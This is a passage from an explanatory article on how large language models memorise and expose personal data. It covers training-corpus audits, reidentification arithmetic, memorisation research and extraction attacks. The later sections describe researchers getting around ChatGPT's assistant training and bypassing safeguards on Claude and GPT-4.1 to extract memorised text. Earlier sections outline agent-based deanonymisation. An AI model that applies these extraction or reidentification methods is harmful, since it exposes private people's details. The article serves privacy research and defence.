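# How large language models can expose people: memorised training data, aggregated public traces and reidentification

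## Personal data in training corpora and the routes by which it can identify someone

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers build one by running an enormous body of writing, its training corpus, through a learning procedure. Most of that writing comes from the web, which contains people's names, addresses, job histories, forum arguments and family news. A model can reproduce personal information from its training corpus. It can also read text that someone gives it, search for more, and work out whom the text is about or who wrote it. Either can lead to reidentification (also called deanonymisation), which means linking a record, text or account without a name to the person behind it.

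### How a web corpus comes together

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages, saves them and follows their links to others. Many corpora draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and gives its archives away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with 0.7 billion of the addresses new to the archive. Dataset curators turn such an archive into a corpus, which is too large for anyone to read through, by extracting the text, removing pages that their filters mark as junk or toxic, and usually removing duplicates. They often add books, code or scientific papers.

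Personal data enters training corpora by several paths, and the person concerned controls few of them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced some individual cases in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. A high school student gave a newspaper an interview and a photograph from a queer event, and the caption, which included the student's full name, ended up in a training dataset. Job seekers posted résumés that listed their children's dates of birth and their referees' phone numbers. Someone posted a military document showing a US social security number on social media. The crawler found a copy of the image on a second site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the number out of the dataset.

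Other personal data comes from websites that publish it in bulk, such as reverse phone lookup services with a page for every number. Some was never meant for the web. The Pile, a corpus behind several openly released models, includes a processed copy of about half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compared that copy with the original collection and found 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in both.

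### What audits have counted

The broadest count of personal data in text comes from *What's In My Big Data?* by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023). They searched ten corpora for strings that look like email addresses, phone numbers or internet (IP) addresses, and checked 100 random matches by hand to estimate each search's precision (the share of its matches that are correct). The table shows four of the ten corpora, with their sizes in tokens (words or fragments of words).

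| Corpus | Tokens | Email addresses (precision) | Phone numbers (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en | 2.7 trillion | 201 million (92%) | 4 billion (66%) |
| RedPajama | 1.0 trillion | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) |
| The Pile | 286 billion | 19.8 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) |
| C4 | 154 billion | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) |

For mC4-en that comes to roughly one phone number per document. The precision figures call for some care, since more than half of the checked "email addresses" in The Pile were something else. But the search covered only three kinds of data, all with a regular format. Pattern matching can't find personal information without one, such as a sentence about someone's divorce.

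Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators assembled from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Developers use such data to train models that connect pictures with words. Chatbots are trained on different data, but it comes from the same source and has the same cleaning problems. The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the set (12.8 million samples), used software to read any text inside the images, and ran a Microsoft tool that flags possible personal data. The tool made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so they counted only what a person had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children.

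To count résumés, the auditors ran a keyword search on a thousandth of the dataset. It returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of those, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the auditors found a public profile or news story under the same name that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. This suggests about 168,000 such résumés in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The auditors report the lower bound, at least 136,000. That figure is conservative because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile to check against.

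CommonPool's download script blurs every face that a detection algorithm marked, unless the user switches blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the algorithm missed at least 100 million real faces.

The audits show that cleaning by software leaves a great deal of personal data in training corpora, but not that any model will repeat it. They also cover corpora that anyone can download, while the makers of the leading commercial models keep theirs closed.

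### From text to weights

A trained model does not keep its corpus as files. It holds weights, the numbers that training sets and that contain whatever the model has learned. Given a run of tokens, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that really follows in the corpus and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real one becomes more probable. Repeated over the whole corpus, this teaches the model grammar, facts and style. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability that the model assigns to an entire text:

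P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model memorises a specific training text when it stores the text closely enough to reproduce it or to assign it unusually high probability. Suppose a page in the corpus gives a woman's name followed by her ten-digit phone number. A model that had learned only what phone numbers look like would spread its probability over billions of possible numbers, so if a model assigns a probability of one half to hers, its weights contain her number. Models memorise only part of a corpus, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare sequences and duplicated ones among those at higher risk. The weights have no separate record for each person, so nobody can look up or delete what a model holds about the woman as they could in a database.

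### Why a few facts are enough

Much personal writing online appears under a pseudonym, a made-up name such as a username that the same person uses across posts. A pseudonym hides the writer's name but not the facts they reveal about themselves. Many of these facts are quasi-identifiers, details such as a birth date or an employer that do not identify anyone alone but can when combined.

Information theory gives a way to add such facts up. One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people contributes

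bits = −log₂ *p*

so rare facts count for more. A primer by EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, works an example with the world population of 2007, 6.625 billion, for which 32.6 bits suffice. Living in the US postal area (ZIP code) 40203, part of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, is worth 23.81 bits. Beverly Hills 90210, with 21,733 residents, is worth only 18.21. A birthday without the year has a probability of 1 in 365 and adds 8.51 bits, and sex adds 1. For the Louisville resident the total is 33.32 bits, just over the line.

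Adding the bits together assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of the others, but often they aren't. Learning that someone is a Capricorn provides 3.58 bits on its own, 1.63 bits if we already know they were born in December, and none if we already know their birthday. Age and sex are also slightly dependent because women live longer, as the blog post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* mentions. Calculating each new fact's probability among the people who already fit the earlier ones corrects for this.

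Even if the attributes are independent, having enough bits to reach the threshold doesn't guarantee identification. The Louisville resident has 451 neighbours in the same postal area, each with a 1 in 730 chance of sharing both birthday and sex. The chance that none of them does is (729/730)⁴⁵¹, or about 54%. A near-certain identification requires a few more bits, which the year of birth supplies.

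The best-known result in the field comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used 1990 census summaries to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to make 87% of the US population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. With town in place of ZIP code the figure was 53%, and with county 18%. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap for certain but suspected the 1990 data, because the complete tables are not broken down by ZIP code and the sample with ZIP codes groups ages in five-year bands. Golle's figure of about six in ten is safer to use because the method is fully described and can be rerun. When month and year of birth replace the full date, Golle's share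 falls from 63% to 4.2%, and with the year alone it falls to 0.2%.

Movements identify people even more readily. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Adding more people to a dataset protects them only slightly. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three known points singled out 98% of those in a dataset of 100,000 people and 93% in one of a million.

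To name a person from a unique combination of facts, someone needs a second source that lists those facts with a name. Sweeney bought such a source for twenty dollars, the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. States were distributing hospital records that lacked names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so the two could be joined on those fields. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later used the same principle to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles.

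Joining sources like this is aggregation, the combining of scattered facts so that together they reveal more than any one of them. For most of the web's history, the effort required limited aggregation. Legal scholars call the resulting protection practical obscurity, meaning that facts about a person may be public and still safe in practice because finding and combining them takes too much work. Hong and colleagues argue that mass scraping already destroys this protection by gathering the facts in one place. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about the models themselves in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They say the models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at lower cost.

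### Five routes to a person

Language models open five routes to a person's identity, and they differ in where the identifying information sits.

Two of these routes can expose a person only if their data was in the training corpus. In extraction, someone queries a model until it outputs text that it memorised, such as an email signature with a phone number. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether it was in the corpus. If a developer trained a model on posts from a support forum for people with HIV, confirming that a post was among them reveals that its author used the forum.

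In authorship attribution, the attacker supplies an unsigned text and the model names the writer from its style and content. This works only if the model saw enough of that writer's other work in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of short stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of under 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. A model that cannot name the writer may still infer traits such as age or location (attribute inference), which serve as quasi-identifiers for the two remaining routes.

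Matching compares two sets of profiles, such as forum accounts and named professional pages, to find pairs that belong to the same person. Web investigation starts from a single account or document and uses an agent, a model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as web search. This is an automated form of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which uses only publicly available sources. In both cases, the clues come from text that the attacker supplies or the agent finds while the model is in use. Training contributes general skill at reading and reasoning, and sometimes existing knowledge about the person. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between training and use from the user's side, noting that prompts, uploaded files and retrieved documents create privacy risks even when no model is being trained.

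How well a defence works depends on the route. Stripping personal data from a corpus before training works against extraction and membership inference, and may make it harder for a model to recognise writers. It does not protect someone whose posts are still online, where an agent can read them.

All five routes produce guesses, which can be judged by their precision, discussed above, and their recall, the share of findable targets that the attacker correctly finds. An attacker who names someone only when sure will have high precision and low recall. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is true. For example, an attack on 10,000 pseudonymous accounts might correctly name 60% of the owners who are in its candidate list, name no one for the other listed owners, and wrongly name someone for 1% of the accounts whose owner is not listed. If half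 the owners are listed, it makes 3,000 correct identifications and 50 false ones, a precision of 98%. If only 100 are listed, it makes 60 correct identifications and 99 false ones, and precision drops to 38%, though the attack and its recall are unchanged. In most of their matching experiments, Lermen and colleagues assume that every account has a true match among the candidates, which is the best case for the attacker, and they vary that assumption separately.

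## How language models memorise their training text

Language models memorise passages as a side effect of learning to predict the next token, because they can predict some passages well only by storing them.

### How training stores a passage

The page in the earlier example gives a woman's name and then her ten-digit phone number. Training scores the model on each token with a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident, correct prediction has a loss near zero. General knowledge of English lowers the loss on most of the page, because similar sentences occur all over the corpus, but it doesn't help the model predict the digits. Each digit has a loss of 3.3 bits until the weights record this particular number. Each time the page comes up in training, the update moves the weights a little closer to recording it.

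Between one appearance of the page and the next, the model trains on a great many other texts, and their updates can undo the shift. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured both effects in Pythia, a family of open models with a public corpus and saved copies from every stage of training. For a text *x*, they split the change in its loss at each training step into contributions, one for each training text *z*:

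contribution of *z* = −(sensitivity of *x*) × (size of *z*'s update) × cos θ

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on *x* reacts to changes in the weights, and θ is the angle between *z*'s update and the direction that would lower the loss on *x* fastest. Training on *z* helps the model predict *x* when cos θ is positive and makes it forget some of *x* when cos θ is negative.

Memorised texts were more closely aligned with their own training updates. The cosine between a text and its update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised texts with more than five copies in the corpus, about 0.25 for those with five or fewer, and 0.18 for texts that the model did not memorise. But updates from the rest of the corpus repeatedly weakened the model's memory of the heavily repeated texts, so it needed further copies to retain them. The rarer memorised texts were mostly unaffected, because other updates were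 nearly at right angles to them. The samples had only 32 texts of each kind, and the researchers simulated the updates instead of recording them during the original training. Still, this is a plausible account of how a model can retain a text that appeared only a few times in its training data.

A model can memorise passages without overfitting, that is, without doing much better on its training corpus than on comparable unseen text. Overfitting is judged by average loss, and if a model memorised one typical passage in every thousand so thoroughly that its loss on those passages fell to zero, its average loss on the corpus would drop by only about 0.1%. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of the problem, found that memorisation began early in training and affected even very rare data in models much smaller than their corpus. Stopping training early, a standard way to limit overfitting,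 did not prevent it. In Pythia, too, the loss on memorised texts diverged from the loss on other texts within the first 1% of training.

### What counts as memorised

There are two common definitions, and they differ in what the tester has to work with.

Testing for discoverable memorisation requires access to the training corpus. The tester splits a passage from the corpus in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the exact second part (the suffix). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 50 tokens for each part as the common choice. Most tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

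A text is extractably memorised if an attacker who does not have the corpus can find a prompt that makes the model output it. This is harder than prompting the model with the text's true prefix, which is usually an excellent cue. Discoverable memorisation, which assumes the true prefix is available, is therefore closer to a worst case. Real attackers can sometimes meet that condition, though. Chen and Shokri point out in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that someone who holds a partly leaked or redacted document already has a true prefix.

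Under either definition, a match with the corpus does not prove memorisation, because a good model can predict common phrases that were not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2, a model with a public corpus, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its corpus and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore prediction rather than memorisation. They propose accepting a claim of memorisation only when the model gives a text a higher probability than it gives matched text from outside the corpus. They would reserve "extractable memorisation" for texts that pass this test and that the model will almost certainly output within a realistic number of queries.

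The comparison matters for personal data because some of it can be guessed. A model may correctly produce a work email address made up of a first name, a surname and the employer's domain even if it never saw that address. It is much harder to explain ten correct digits of a private phone number by guessing.

### Extraction by repeated sampling

Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, but people mostly use models that sample, choosing each token at random according to its probability. An attacker can then simply ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this into a measure. Let *q* be the probability that the model generates the target text in one attempt, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent attempts all fail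 with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(extracted within *n* samples) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

To reach a chance of at least *p*, the attacker needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

For *q* = 0.01 and a 90% chance, this is log(0.1) / log(0.99) = 229.1, which rounds up to 230 samples. A hundred samples give a 63% chance.

| *q* for the whole text | Average probability per token (50 tokens) | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 90% chance |
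|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | 76% | about 693,000 | about 2.3 million |

The second column is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and small differences in it correspond to large differences in the chance of outputting the whole passage. A model that gives every token of a passage a 76% chance has clearly learned something about it, but will output the whole passage on average once in a million attempts.

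Greedy tests can miss texts that sampling finds easily. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the largest Pythia model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix and second for the next one, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and diverged from the passage. Sampling produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email excerpts from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while the maximum with unlimited sampling was 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

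To check whether these matches were lucky guesses, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from outside the corpus. With 500,000 samples and a required success chance of 90%, the smaller of the two models reproduced 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of those it had trained on. So most of the matches reflect memorisation. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a phone number that can be called but hard for a medical history.

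A model can memorise text that nobody will ever extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues found that, for books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token suffix could be evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it, because comparable unseen text had even lower probabilities.

### Size, repetition and context

The standard reference on what drives memorisation is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested whether the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, could reproduce the exact next 50 tokens of a training sequence. The share of sequences extracted rose with model size, the number of copies in the corpus and the length of the prefix. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, meaning that multiplying a factor by a given amount added a similar number of percentage points each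 time. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. The largest model completed 33% of the test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

The researchers deliberately filled the test set with duplicated text, so these percentages do not describe the corpus as a whole. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the full corpus. Later estimates vary widely, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. To rule out the possibility that bigger models are merely better at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, a similar model trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

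Studies of finished models cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from the effects of a text's other properties, because text that appears often on the web may also be simpler. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that, among sequences with few copies, models memorised structurally simple ones more. A cleaner test is to plant texts in a corpus and choose at random how many copies each one gets. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues did this with book passages, invented biographies and other material, which they inserted between 0 and 256 times into corpora of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

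Their results confirm that repetition itself causes memorisation, and that larger models memorise text from fewer copies. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, an 8-billion-parameter model filled in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the tester supplied the rest of the biography. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. Sixteen copies would presumably have even less effect among the trillions of tokens in a commercial corpus, though the models trained on such corpora are also much larger.

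Memorisation also depends on when a text appears in training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when Wei and colleagues planted them only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more than usual when they planted them only in the last quarter. This is consistent with the finding that Pythia memorised much of its text early if later copies stop a model from forgetting what it has memorised, as Eichin and colleagues observed for heavily repeated passages.

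### Near-duplicates and mosaic memory

Counting only exact copies of a text understates a model's exposure to it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) showed in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a model also memorises a passage from altered versions of it. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and trained models further on data containing each passage and modified copies of it. They then asked how many exact copies would produce the same degree of memorisation.

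A version of a passage with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 13% to 19% as much. Splitting the passage into 20-token blocks, with ten random tokens between them, left its contribution at 70% of an exact copy's. Replacement words that fitted the meaning reinforced the original only slightly more than random ones did, so most of the effect came from the unchanged tokens.

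Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned data. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose curators had removed duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 near-duplicates that differed in about 10% of their tokens. If each of these adds 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and the effects add up, together they contribute more than the exact copies. Deduplication that searches only for exact matches leaves near-duplicates in place. Small differences between pages, such as a date or job title, do little to protect someone whose contact details appear on many of them.

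### How much a model can hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorise in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so describing it without the model takes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. If a trained model allows a shorter description, the bits saved must be in its weights. The researchers trained models on larger and larger datasets until the total number of bits saved stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

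Other methods give lower estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports roughly 0.8 for a different family of small models trained to memorise random labels. The figure evidently depends on the model and the task, so 3.6 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

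Even so, this limit rules out storing the whole corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per training token. But ten random digits take only 33 bits, so in principle the same capacity could hold more than 800 million phone numbers if the model stored nothing else. The limit means that a model has to drop most of its corpus, but it can't be used to predict whose details the model keeps.

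Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after removing duplicates with unusual care. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the remaining "extraction" was all prediction. This result is compatible with the other studies, which used corpora full of repeats and, in some cases, much larger models. It suggests that a prefix test detects no memorisation of a typical passage that occurs only once. The result is an average, though, so it allows for exceptions, such as the rarely repeated texts that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia.

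### Which personal details a model stores word for word

Language models seldom memorise a fact about a private person that was stated only once in their training text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of what a single exposure does. They reran the last 50-billion-token stage of training for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with certain documents swapped in, then compared the result with the official version, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. For documents that were new to both models, one exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which made each token about 2% more probable.

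If that average applied to a ten-digit phone number with one token per digit, the chance of generating it would rise from one in ten billion to one in eight billion. The effect is probably larger for digits than for ordinary words, because the model's initial predictions for digits are so uncertain, but the chance would still have to rise enormously before the model was likely to generate the number. The effect also fades, and documents from about the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. When the researchers inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect grew almost linearly with the number of copies.

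The personal data most at risk is therefore the kind that people and websites repeat without thinking. An office worker may end every email with the same name, job title and phone number. A company may put the same press contact under each of its announcements, and a website may print its owner's address in the footer of every page. Such blocks are prone to memorisation because they appear in many nearly identical copies, with the same words always before the phone number or address. The fixed wording also helps an attacker, who can often reconstruct it from the person's name and employer. Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile, using the preceding text as the prefix, and found that extraction rose with the number of repeats.

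People can't easily tell whether a model is likely to have memorised their details. That depends on how often the text occurs in the training corpus, which the person who wrote it has no way to count. Someone may post a phone number once, and other sites may then copy the page, quote it or list the number in a directory.

### Knowledge without a stored text

A model can also give facts about a person without having stored any particular text about them. A well-known politician's name and birthplace appear together in thousands of articles, each worded differently, so training strengthens the link between the two more than it strengthens the model's recall of any one sentence. The model can then answer a question about the birthplace however the question is phrased, even if it cannot reproduce a sentence from any of the articles.

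Wei and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained models on many rewordings of the same invented biographies. The models could still supply the personal details, even when the wording changed. A test for exact suffixes can miss this knowledge, and removing one document from the corpus would hardly affect it, because the other documents contain the same facts.

Private people have fewer articles written about them, but many write a lot themselves. In another *Hubble* experiment, the researchers planted chat conversations in the training data under random usernames, each written to fit a persona. They gave the trained model a username and ten persona descriptions and tested whether it picked the right one. The task was difficult but possible, so the model had learned some link between the username and the persona's traits from the conversations alone. A model may become familiar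 with someone's writing from scattered posts in a similar way, and this familiarity lets it name the author of an unsigned text.

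## Extracting training data from released models

Extraction studies measure how much memorised text an outsider can recover by querying a model. Most are untargeted, meaning the researchers collect whatever training text comes out, no matter whom it concerns. A targeted attack tries to recover a particular person's data, such as their phone number. The best-known results come from untargeted attacks and from extracting the text of books, so they do not measure how likely a model is to reveal a given person's details.

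### Generate, rank, verify

In an untargeted study, researchers first have the model generate a large amount of text, often by prompting it with short snippets of web pages. Most of this text is new writing, so they rank the outputs by how likely they are to contain memorised text. They then check the top candidates against the training corpus or, if the developer keeps the corpus secret, against the web.

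Ranking usually starts from perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 10 means that its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Memorised text has low perplexity, but so does a list of the numbers from 1 to 100, or a sentence repeated many times. Researchers therefore compare perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as a smaller model's perplexity or how far a compression program can shrink the text. A repeated sentence shrinks to almost nothing, so any decent model should predict it well. But if a model predicts a block of contact details well, it has probably trained on them, because such text hardly shrinks.

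### GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) applied this design to GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples using three methods and ranked each set by each of six measures. For each of the 18 combinations, they picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 and searched the web for them by hand. OpenAI, which had not published the corpus, then checked the samples against it. Anyone can download GPT-2, so the work mainly required computing time and hours of searching.

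Of the 1,800 samples, 604 were distinct pieces of memorised text. With the simplest way of generating text, ranking by perplexity alone found 9 memorised samples in 100, while the best combination of generation and ranking methods found 67.

Much of the extracted text was material such as news, software licences and error logs. Of the 604 memorised examples, 46 named individuals, not counting people in the news. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals, so about one example in 38 contained a private person's contact details. One gave the full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number of someone who had put these details online as the contact for a software project.

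Carlini and colleagues stress that some of the text they extracted came from only one document, such as six usernames from a chat log, but a single document can repeat a string many times. Each random string that they traced to a single document occurred at least 10 times in it. OpenAI had run GPT-2 through its corpus about 12 times, so the model was trained on each of these strings about 120 times or more. They also tested links that appeared with varying frequency on one web page. Of the links they report, GPT-2 reproduced all that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 8 or 17 times.

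GPT-2 reproduced some text that was no longer on the page it came from, so deleting text from a page does not remove it from models already trained on it. GPT-2 also combined separate memorised texts. One output described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer.

### Open models and ChatGPT

Checking by hand kept the GPT-2 count low. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check with an index that quickly finds any string in terabytes of text. They counted an output as extracted if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus. They chose that threshold by comparing news articles with corpora that predated them. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure.

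The researchers generated a billion tokens from each of nine models whose training data was public. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens belonged to sequences copied from the training data, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different copied sequences of 50 tokens. For models whose training data was secret, the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of text merged from four public datasets. They found about 166,000 copied sequences from GPT-2, compared with 604 examples in the earlier study. The two counts are not quite comparable, because one long passage contains many overlapping sequences and the new study generated over six times as much text. But most of the increase must come from better checking, so the earlier attack had probably worked far better than anyone could verify.

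Extracting training data from ChatGPT was harder because OpenAI had trained it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the version available to developers in 2023. With ordinary queries, only 0.02% of 50 million generated tokens came from copied sequences, a lower share than for any of the other models. The researchers found a way around the assistant training that raised the rate about 150-fold. Queries costing $200 produced over 10,000 different memorised texts, the longest of which ran to more than 4,000 characters.

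Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays, then checked whether each match appeared in their nine terabytes of text. They confirmed memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data, and the rest presumably contained made-up details.

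The 16.9% figure applies to outputs of the attack, not to ordinary ChatGPT answers. Unlike the GPT-2 count, it doesn't separate private people from businesses, and the researchers say they recovered the data of dozens of individuals. A short string such as a name could also appear in the nine terabytes by coincidence. But the nine terabytes covered only part of ChatGPT's training data. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found memorised text in 150, while the automatic check had found it in 70.

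A larger budget would have recovered more. Over 93% of the memorised strings had come up only once, and when nearly every find is new, most of the stock is still unseen. The Good–Turing method makes this precise by estimating the chance that the next find is new as

(strings found exactly once) / (total finds)

Applying it repeatedly gave a lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues think the true total is closer to hundreds of millions, about a gigabyte of text, but that estimate assumes ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model.

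The assistant training had hidden the memorised text without erasing it. The researchers took the 1,000 longest texts they had extracted and gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each, and it completed 3.5% of them exactly. A related model with less assistant training completed 75% of the same texts. A simple completion test can therefore miss text that a chat model has memorised.

The attack worked on only one of the commercial models the researchers tried at the time. They told OpenAI about it three months before publishing. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks and reports extracting thousands of training examples from proprietary models, including ChatGPT.

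### Near-complete books from commercial models

The largest extractions from commercial models have been of books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, checked whether its continuation roughly matched the original, and then kept asking it to continue. They first bypassed the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but did not need to for Gemini and Grok.

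They scored each attempt by the share of the book that the model reproduced in order and nearly word for word:

near-verbatim recall = matched words / words in the book

The researchers counted only passages with at least 100 matching words and, at most, small gaps. The companies do not publish their training data, so the match itself had to be strong enough to show that the model had trained on the text. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

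| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. In a further test, the researchers recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals, so GPT-4.1's 4.0% figure reflects its refusals as well as what it had memorised.

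These are the most striking extraction results so far, but the researchers had mostly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most attempts on the books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the companies. The study did not measure the extraction of personal data.

The study also covers models that companies have since replaced. By late November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems tested. The percentages are weak evidence about newer commercial models, which have different training corpora and safeguards. Larger models tend to memorise more text, but better safeguards block more of it, so the amount that can be extracted could have risen or fallen. As the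 ChatGPT experiment showed, an outsider cannot tell from a new model's refusal whether it has memorised the text.

Open models are easier to check. Cooper and colleagues also ran their Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 with 50-token endings, and the model exactly completed 0.74% of the passages from its training corpus. It completed one of 5,000 similar passages that were meant to be outside the corpus, but that passage turned out to be in it.

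### From books to people

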